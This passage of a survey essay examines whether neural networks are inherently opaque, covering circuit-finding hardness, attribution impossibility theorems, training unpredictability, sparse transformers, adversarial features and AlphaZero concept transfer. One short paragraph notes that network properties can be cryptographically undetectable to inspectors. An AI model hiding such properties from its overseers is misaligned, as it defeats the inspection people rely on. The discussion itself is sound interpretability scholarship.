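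Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a circuit with a weaker guarantee is always quick. At least one unit in this "quasi-minimal circuit" is known to be essential, but others may be superfluous. They suggest that a well-known automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding such circuits. Finding units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another is also quick.

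However, they prove that no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one. Restricting the problem to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't help in general. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input rather than just one. They think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set so often fail on other inputs.

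All these results concern the worst case, the hardest network anyone could construct. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against this, because present methods often find circuits that are inconsistent with one another or don't match the network. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since poor methods and loose tests would produce the same results even in a network whose circuits were easy to find. Their results also offer a practical way forward, because finding a small circuit for one input can be translated into 3-SAT. That problem is hard in the worst case too, but software routinely solves very large instances of it that arise in practice.

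### What happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorems of this kind depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the best-known assumptions in the field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

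None of the results on circuits and reasons depends on the hypothesis. Most of them assume only that P differs from NP, which is unproven. The results on shallow networks and small circuits assume that two other classes, FPT and W[1], differ. A problem is in FPT if its difficulty comes only from one quantity, such as the circuit's size k, so it stays manageable in a large network when k is small. Finding k mutual friends is the standard example of a problem thought to be outside FPT. The comparison of 6 with 36 layers depends on a related assumption.

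The refutation weakens the case for that separation. If the hypothesis had been true, the search for k friends among n people would have needed roughly n^k steps in the worst case, and FPT and W[1] would have had to differ. That argument no longer holds, though Fortnow points out that a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true. Researchers continue to assume the separation. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026), a paper on logical formulas posted two weeks after the refutation, offers W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem is intractable.

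The new algorithm also shows that a theorem about growth rates may have little bearing on problems of realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound still tries every possibility on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm overturned decades of belief about 3-SAT, but it makes no difference to any puzzle that people can write down. Hardness theorems can be misleading in the same way, because a problem that becomes impossible at enormous sizes may be manageable at the size of an actual network.

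### Scores for each input

Many tools for explaining a model's decisions use feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, which include some of the most popular ones. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

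Completeness alone is enough to show the difficulty when there is only one input. Suppose two banks score applicants by income, on a scale from 1 to 5, and each income is equally common:

| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's score | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Bank B's score | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An applicant with an income of 3 gets a score of 6 from both banks, which is 2 above the average, so both attribute +2 to income. But earning a little more would raise the applicant's score at Bank A and lower it at Bank B. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which bank it came from. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the models can be complicated enough, a test that uses only the attribution can predict how the output responds to small changes no better than guessing would.

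This is a serious problem for an applicant who wants to know what to do differently and receives only a list of scores. But it hardly hinders understanding the model, because anyone who can run the model can enter an income of 4 and see what happens.

According to a newer theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose a person's height in centimetres and in inches are both inputs, with small measurement errors. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the centimetres, and another an equally good model that relies mostly on the inches. A faithful ranking would put centimetres first for one model and inches first for the other, so it would not be stable. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the whole proof has been checked in the proof-checking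 language Lean. However, the conflict arises only between different models, and each model may still have a correct ranking of its own.

### Shorter than the shortest program

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives an argument that applies to every model and every method of explanation. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to follow. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. If the two agreed everywhere, the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

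Rao's argument is sound, but it depends on how simple the model is. The network that adds modulo 113 has over 200,000 weights, yet a one-line program gives the same answers. The function it computes has very low Kolmogorov complexity, so a short explanation can be exactly right. The number of weights in a network therefore doesn't show where Rao's limit lies. There is also no general way to calculate the limit, because no procedure can find the length of the shortest program in every case.

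Some functions have no short explanation. With ten inputs that are each on or off, there are 2^1024 possible functions with a yes-or-no output. Fewer than 2^1001 programs have 1,000 bits or less, so at most about one function in 8 million has a program that short. A function picked at random is almost certain to need a program nearly as long as a full table of its answers. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a network that does well on new examples must have learned regularities, so it is not such a function.

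Rao also proves that the complexity of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for functions that change smoothly. He concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error. This conclusion holds if an explanation has to reproduce everything the model does. But Rao also shows that an explanation of a limited range of cases can be much simpler, and for a person who was refused a loan, the relevant range is small.

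The definition is also too loose, because it requires only that an explanation match the network's behaviour. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" would count as a perfect explanation of the adding network. A theorem about inputs and outputs cannot establish whether people can understand the mechanism that connects them.

### Proofs that use a mechanism

Researchers have also obtained positive results by using what they know about a network to prove guarantees about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list.

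One way to prove that a network finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 17 million lists, which is manageable, but with ten numbers there are about 10^18. The alternative is to use the network's mechanism. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can cover many lists at once by showing that the largest number always outweighs the others by a large enough margin. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees.

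The shortest proofs, however, guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks had. A real network contains many small irregularities, and a proof must allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. A thousand irregularities of size 0.01 could add up to 10, although the total will usually be around 0.3 if their directions are random. A proof cannot assume that they are random, and in a large network the worst-case allowance soon outweighs everything else.

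Newer methods aim for more limited guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an automated search for circuits with provable properties, such as remaining faithful under small changes to the input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same if the examples used to find it change by no more than a set amount.

### Do surprising facts have reasons?

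ARC hopes to avoid the worst-case allowance by accepting arguments weaker than proofs. Its approach depends on the idea that a network's surprising behaviour always has a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that apparently outrageous coincidences do not happen without a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

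The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logical circuits, not parts of a neural network, and their input can always be recovered from their output. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10^445.

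Some circuits nevertheless have this property. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason of some kind. More exactly, it conjectures that a quick procedure can check a circuit using a fairly short piece of advice about it. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the procedure accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does.

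If the conjecture is true, it supports the view that networks have explanations, since a trained network's low error is also far too unlikely to be an accident. But the support is indirect, because the conjecture is about logical circuits and ARC extends it to networks by analogy. The conjecture also implies only that the advice exists. The advice might be very hard to find, and it need not make sense to a person. ARC considers it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable.

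The conjecture may never be settled, since ARC suspects that it is true but unprovable from the usual axioms of mathematics, though it could still be refuted. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which gives critics more claims to try to refute. ARC has since developed another conjecture, called the "matching sampling principle" in *Low probability estimation*, that estimates from a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. ARC also uses this comparison with sampling as a practical test on its small networks.

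The 99% figure matters because if the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to the claim that NP equals coNP. Every true claim that a puzzle has no solution would then have a short proof that a computer could check quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false. ARC's version allows a few exceptions, so many experts may find it plausible.

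The same distinction between "every" and "nearly every" applies to the hardness theorems. They rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but showing that fast methods usually fail on trained networks would take evidence about those networks. The claim that mathematics rules out understanding is therefore unsupported for typical networks.

Guarantees still matter when someone may have a reason to hide something. Cryptographers have shown that some properties of a network can be undetectable in practice, even to someone with all the weights. An inspector who receives a network from a stranger cannot assume it is typical.

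## Does learning from data make opacity unavoidable?

The hardness theorems do not establish what kind of network training usually produces, but many researchers expect networks that people cannot read. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" in the technical literature that opacity is an intrinsic property of machine learning systems. If that view is right, nobody can get the benefits of machine learning without the opacity.

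### A network's history and its present workings

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A network is *training-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot explain how its weights resulted from the training data, and *inference-opaque* if they cannot explain why it gives the outputs it does. The philosopher Florian Boge similarly distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity.

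Søgaard argues that the two problems are independent. Training usually starts from random weights, so a network could, by extraordinary luck, start with exactly the weights that another network reached after months of training. The two networks would be identical and therefore equally easy to read, even though only one of them had been trained.

Søgaard then asks which properties of networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. The test is to add one property to a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and see whether the model becomes opaque.

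| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuous values instead of yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinear functions | No | No |
| Hidden units with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Learning step by step from small batches of examples | No | Yes, if the order of the examples affects the result |

Neither nonlinear functions nor hidden units are enough to make a network opaque. People understand many nonlinear functions, such as an income tax with a tax-free allowance, which works much like ReLU. Scientists also often combine several quantities into one, as hidden units do, for example when they use mass as shorthand for volume times density.

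Size can make an explanation too long to follow without making a program's weights hard to trace to the training data. If a simple program classifies film reviews by their words, its verdict on a short review can be explained by four positive words outweighing two negative ones. For a very long review, the list of relevant words would be too long to keep in mind, but each word's weight would still be easy to trace, because it depends only on how often the word appears in positive and negative training reviews. A network with just two weights can be harder to trace, since thousands of examples may have adjusted each weight in an order that nobody recorded.

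Søgaard draws from these cases the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. ARC's network with 432 weights is a problem for this hypothesis because it remains largely unexplained, and the far larger adding network turned out to be easier to explain. Size can make a network unreadable *upon inspection*, which is the test in Søgaard's definition, but it is a poor guide to how well research can explain the network.

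### Why training is hard to predict

Stein and Raidl argue that three features of training, which it shares with complex natural systems, limit how well people can understand it. A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show two of them. Its output is a·b·x, and it should learn to output 1 when x is 1. With the squared loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent repeats this update:

```
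new a = a + 0.2 * b * (1 - a*b)
new b = b + 0.2 * a * (1 - a*b)
```

| Both weights start at | Both weights after 40 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | about −1 |

The table shows sensitivity to the starting weights. Stein and Raidl note that in real networks, the exact values matter less than the method for drawing them at random. They cite an experiment in which a network learned its task with one method but failed with another that differed in a single parameter. In a different experiment, the choice of method changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. By comparison, the error rate in the best-known image recognition contest fell from 16% to 2.3% between 2012 and 2017.

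The update rule creates feedback between the weights. The change in weight a depends on weight b, and the change in b depends on a, so nobody can follow either one alone. In a large network, each weight's change can depend on all the other weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no manageable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks. Researchers have to generalise from experiments instead, and some of the results have failed to replicate.

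The remaining feature is sensitivity to the data. A network that sees simple shapes before complicated ones may be more accurate than one that sees them mixed together. In another case, researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

Meteorologists face similar difficulties, but they also cannot measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas people who train networks have the algorithm, the data and every weight. According to Stein and Raidl, network trainers still cannot predict even roughly what will happen without running the training. Removing the three features would fundamentally change how networks learn, so they conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream", except where engineers build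 interpretable algorithms from the outset.

### From an unpredictable history to an unreadable result

This conclusion is plausible for training, but it does not apply to the finished network. In the two-weight example, a tiny change in the starting weights determines whether both end at 1 or both end at −1. Both results are easy to read, and they compute the same thing because −1 times −1 is 1.

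Søgaard's example of identical networks supports the same point more generally. Someone interpreting a finished network needs to understand the solution only after training has found it. This is compatible with *The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 conference paper, which calls training "a regime of essential opacity" because researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution it will find and can understand it only afterwards.

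Even training may be less opaque than Stein and Raidl fear. One of their puzzling examples is grokking, a delayed improvement that Nanda and colleagues largely explained without accounting for every update of every weight. Stein and Raidl themselves recommend this kind of solution when they suggest looking for the right level of "coarse-graining". Similarly, an ecologist can describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall without following every hunt.

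The argument still depends on the premise that training tends to produce tangled networks. There is reason to expect this, because ordinary training rewards a network only for low loss, which gives a tidy solution no advantage over a messy one that performs equally well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual outcome as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". But since this outcome depends on what training rewards, changing the reward may change it.

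### Sutton's bitter lesson

A deeper reason to expect tangled representations would be that the knowledge itself is tangled. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and finds that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helped at first, but general methods that used much more computation later overtook them. The chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go, speech recognition and computer vision have similar histories.

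Sutton concludes that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should not build simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry into a program, because the world those ideas describe is endlessly complex. They should build in only methods that can discover this complexity.

The history is good evidence that learning and search outperform hand-built concepts, but much weaker evidence that people cannot read what a learning system discovers, since Sutton's examples compare how well programs perform, not how well anyone understands them. The 1997 chess program is even evidence against a close link between performance and opacity. Its general method outperformed human concepts and its programmers knew how it worked, though learning played little part in it. In the adding network, learning itself led to something familiar, because training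 produced rotations that nobody had built in.

Sutton may still be right about systems that have to deal with the whole world. Researchers have yet to establish empirically how much of a language model's ability depends on general mechanisms and how much on its enormous store of particular facts.

### Simple models for noisy data

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many important decisions do not require a choice between accuracy and readability. She favours interpretable models, which people can follow without a separate explanation. Her argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) reasons that if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

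Having many good models does not by itself make it likely that one of them is simple. Søgaard mentions that ten weights in a layer can be rearranged in over 3.5 million equivalent ways, and none of those arrangements is simpler than the others. Rudin's argument depends on having models that compute different functions. Suppose a wavy curve predicts a person's risk from their age. If many curves close to it do about equally well, a smooth curve through the middle of the waves is probably among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turns this idea into theorems, which assume, for instance, that the simple models can come close to the complicated ones.

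Noise, or random variation in the outcomes, makes so many models about equally good. Suppose a court tests models on 1,000 defendants. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, chance typically shifts its measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. If its true accuracy is 99%, the typical shift is only 0.3 points. A complex model's one-point advantage is therefore hard to detect when accuracy is near 70% and much easier to detect when it is near 99%. Noise also makes complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of those are about equally good. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, 2023) showed that noisier data lead to larger shares of near-best models in this way, and noted that these shares are often large for tables of data about criminal justice, health care, lending and education.

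Rudin thinks that Breiman, who believed accuracy required complexity, was comparing complex models with ones that were *too* simple. One of her examples is recidivism, or reoffending. The risk falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent. With invented figures, the problem looks like this:

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually rearrested | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
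| Best straight line | 52% | 45% | 38% | 31% | 24% |

A generalised additive model would be as accurate here as a neural network, and both would easily beat the straight line, so beating the line doesn't require a black box. A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each fact, such as age or number of previous arrests, and adds up the values from the curves. A judge could look at the curve for age and object to it. Rudin writes that models like this can fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

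She also points out that finding the best simple model is a hard computational problem. Breiman's own 1984 method for building decision trees relied on shortcuts. Current programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, and sometimes list all the good ones. This fits Sutton's lesson fairly well, since these programs also learn from data and use large amounts of computation, some of it to find a model that people can read.

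Readable models can also help people improve the data. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalls trying to predict failures in New York's power grid from records that went back to the 1880s. Her black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above what the black boxes had achieved.

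Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, mostly those with tabular data. She accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language. There are exceptions among images, such as AsymMirai, which predicts breast cancer up to five years ahead from a localised difference between the two breasts. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, a Duke University dissertation, reports that AsymMirai's accuracy is close to the best available. For language models, Rudin told AIhub that "we currently have no idea" how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She still called on policymakers, in an interview with Gulan (2026), to bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless there is a compelling reason to use them.

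Her explanation for the difference between tables and language is incomplete, though. She classifies language as a problem without noise, like deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, but language models learn by predicting the next word, and a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" can continue in many ways. The amount of data may explain the difference better. With a million test cases instead of 1,000, chance would shift the 70% figure by only about 0.05 percentage points, so even a very small advantage of a complex model would be detectable. Language models train on far more text than that. If the amount of data is the explanation, simple models may become less suitable for some problems as records accumulate, although the number of defendants limits how many records a court can collect.

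### Language models with mostly zero weights

Language is therefore the harder test of whether engineers can design a learning system to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

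To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

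One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention component uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark.

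Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, which is above it, but the same two among 20 tokens average only 0.1. The model should therefore make mistakes on very long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on such lists, which suggests that ordinary networks may use a similar mechanism.

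These explanations are good by the standards that apply to networks, because they predict mistakes that nobody had seen, but they cover very little. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. The quotation circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units.

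Later work supports the idea that sparsity itself makes a network easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues also found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to interpret. Søgaard's emphasis on size needs correction because the number of connections per unit seems to matter at least as much as the total number of weights.

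### The price of a readable network

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the computing needed, but they think this kind of sparse model can never be as efficient as a dense one, even on specially designed chips, because sending each weight to its own destination takes extra wiring.

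They hope to use sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

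The sparse models count strongly against the claim that learning itself produces opacity. Their training has all three features that Stein and Raidl describe (random initial weights, gradient descent and dependence on the data), yet their circuits are much easier to read than those in dense models. Stein and Raidl allow for algorithms that are interpretable from the outset, but in doing so they concede the main point, that unpredictable training does not have to produce an unreadable network. Cammarata's retrained vision model, with its far more legible last layer, also suggests that design matters and that legibility need not always require giving up so much.

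For noisy tables of data, opacity is usually avoidable with little or no loss of accuracy. For language, the present evidence fits the view that opacity comes from the cheapest known way of learning. That method is cheaper by a factor of 100 or more, which is enough to explain why companies sell dense models, even if opacity is avoidable in principle.

That view would be wrong if readable language models stopped improving at some level of ability, no matter how much anyone spent on them. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If the circuits for a fixed set of tasks stayed small throughout the series,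 cost would be the main obstacle. If the circuits kept growing no matter how sparse the models were, Sutton's claim about irredeemable complexity would look much stronger.

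## Do machines use concepts that people cannot grasp?

A sparse network with small circuits could still be hard to understand if its units stood for things that mean nothing to people. The circuit for closing quotation marks is easy to follow partly because people already know what a quotation mark is. Making networks sparser would therefore not resolve the third claim in the first section, that people cannot understand the concepts a learned system uses.

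### No common measure

In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher Beatrice Fazi (2021) makes perhaps the strongest case that machines use concepts people cannot grasp. One of her examples is a program that learns to recognise handwritten zeros from thousands of scans. A person might describe a zero as an upright oval, whereas the program detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels. Fazi holds that people would not and could not have arrived at these representations themselves. She calls human and machine abstraction "incommensurable", meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them.

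Fazi argues that people can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and that people and computing machines have none. Tools designed to translate a network's workings into human terms may therefore fail, however good they become. She suggests that researchers who open the black box may find nothing to translate, because "the possibility of human representation never existed in the first place".

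The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where the standard example is the side and diagonal of a square. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. People still understand the diagonal, and 99/70 of the side is within 0.01% of its length. So one thing can be approximated by another as closely as anyone needs, even when the two have no common measure.

Fazi takes the term more directly from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who applied it to successive scientific theories. Kuhn distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. People cannot translate a term that has no equivalent in the other theory, but they can still learn what it means. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", for example, yet historians of chemistry learn to use the term correctly. Fazi cites this distinction against researchers who treat explaining a network as translating it.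 The distinction also limits her own conclusion, because people may still be able to learn a concept that nobody can translate.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that nobody could recognise something as a set of concepts without being able to translate much of it. Shane Denson put this objection to Fazi, who replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that language models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. If so, it is unclear why a model's representations should count as concepts of the world that people lack.

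Paul Humphreys, whose definition of essential opacity appears in the first section, came to a similar worry through the philosophy of science. In 2017, he and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some representations inside computers are "permanently unknowable". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* explains what he later meant by representational opacity. Scientists usually keep control of a computation by translating it into the terms of their field, and Humphreys thought that deep networks often prevent this for two reasons. Their representations are implicit, so people have to infer what they refer to, and each representation is spread over many units, each of which helps to represent many things.

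*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist choosing what a program should measure in a brain scan might pick the thickness of the cortex. A network that constructs its own measurements may produce quantities that have no clear meaning for psychiatrists.

Neither of Humphreys's reasons shows that anything is permanently unknowable. He says the methods for making the necessary inferences are often unknown, but this describes the current state of research. Familiar concepts can also be distributed. If a network spread the concept "this text is French" over a thousand units, people could easily understand the concept even though it would be hard to find.

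### Three ways to lack a concept

When nobody can make sense of something in a network, there are at least three possible reasons:

- People lack the concept but could learn it. For years, researchers saw only cats and cars in the unit that Cammarata now reads as a V-shape detector, though anyone can see the V once someone points it out.
- People can use the concept but cannot put it into words. Most people recognise a friend's handwriting at a glance, but few could write down a rule that would let a stranger do the same.
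- People cannot acquire the concept at all, however long and well anyone teaches them.

Only a concept that people cannot acquire would make a network essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Such a concept is hard to identify, because people who fail to learn a concept may just have been taught it badly. Most of the evidence for strange machine concepts is consistent with all three explanations.

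### Patterns too faint to see

The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that they arise because networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as aberrations.

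Their definitions cover any task with two possible answers. Suppose y is +1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a picture of a cat. A feature f assigns each picture x a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all pictures.

```
useful:           average of  y * f(x)                    >= ρ   for some ρ > 0
robustly useful:  average of  (lowest y * f(x + δ))       >= γ   for some γ > 0
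```

Here δ is any change to the picture small enough to be allowed, and "lowest" means the value after the most damaging such change. A useful feature is non-robust if small changes can destroy or reverse its connection with the right answer.

A feature can be invisible to people and still be reliable. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and the brightness of each varies randomly and independently by about 1 unit. On average, each pixel is 0.02 units brighter than normal in pictures of dogs and 0.02 units darker in pictures of cats. A guess based on one pixel would be right 50.8% of the time. But if we add up how much every pixel differs from normal, the total averages +200 for dogs and −200 for cats, with a random variation of only about 100, so a guess based on the total is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a dog picture by 0.04 units moves the expected total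 from +200 to −200, and a network that relies on the total will almost always answer "cat".

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.
2. They picked a class at random, such as "cat".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat.
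4. They labelled the picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

The new network was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A person who learned from those pictures would call every dog a cat, but the network still got about 44% of ordinary photographs right. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

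Ilyas and colleagues point out that methods for explaining image classifiers hide features the network uses if they show only what people find meaningful. They conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people unless the way networks are trained also changes. They made one such change by building a training set that mostly contained robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network that was much harder to fool.

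People cannot see the brightness rule above in any single picture, but they can state it in one sentence. A stranger rule would rely on a random half of the pixels being brighter in dog pictures and the other half being darker. It would predict just as well, but its only full description would be a list of 10,000 signs. This is the most plausible candidate for a concept that people cannot acquire. They could apply it with a computer and know why it works and how an attacker might exploit it, but they would have no sense of the pattern it detects.

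### Discoveries or artefacts?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether the features that networks detect in this way are real properties of the world that people have missed or artefacts of how networks process data. For example, the bright rings near the sun in some photographs are artefacts of the camera lens, but a person who knew nothing about lenses might take them for objects in the sky. The rings still have predictive value, because they are a sign of a strong light nearby.

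The riddle in the title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Each also fits his invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue. Networks may generalize from patterns that people would not, and accuracy on past photographs cannot show which patterns will continue to hold.

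Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* also discusses "rubbish images", which look like nonsense to people but networks classify as if they showed something. These images make the artefact explanation more attractive, but they do not prove it for the patterns in the mislabelled training set, which carried over to ordinary photographs.

Later research suggests that there are several kinds of invisible pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that real features should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways, and that the invisible ones mostly are not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some adversarial examples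 as "bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights that involve no such features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in a footnote.

Testing the patterns on photographs from different cameras, countries and decades could separate properties from artefacts. A pattern that predicts cats only in CIFAR-10 reflects how people assembled that dataset. So far the experiments show that image classifiers use signals that people overlook, which is a weaker conclusion than Fazi's. Even the strangest signals predict human categories such as "cat", since people supplied the labels.

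### Teaching grandmasters to play like AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test of unfamiliar concepts because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. It also plays better than any person, so people may be able to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

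The researchers chose the concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because the better version had probably learned something late in training that mattered there.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. They looked for a direction in the activations, using as few units as possible, along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. They treated this direction as a candidate concept.
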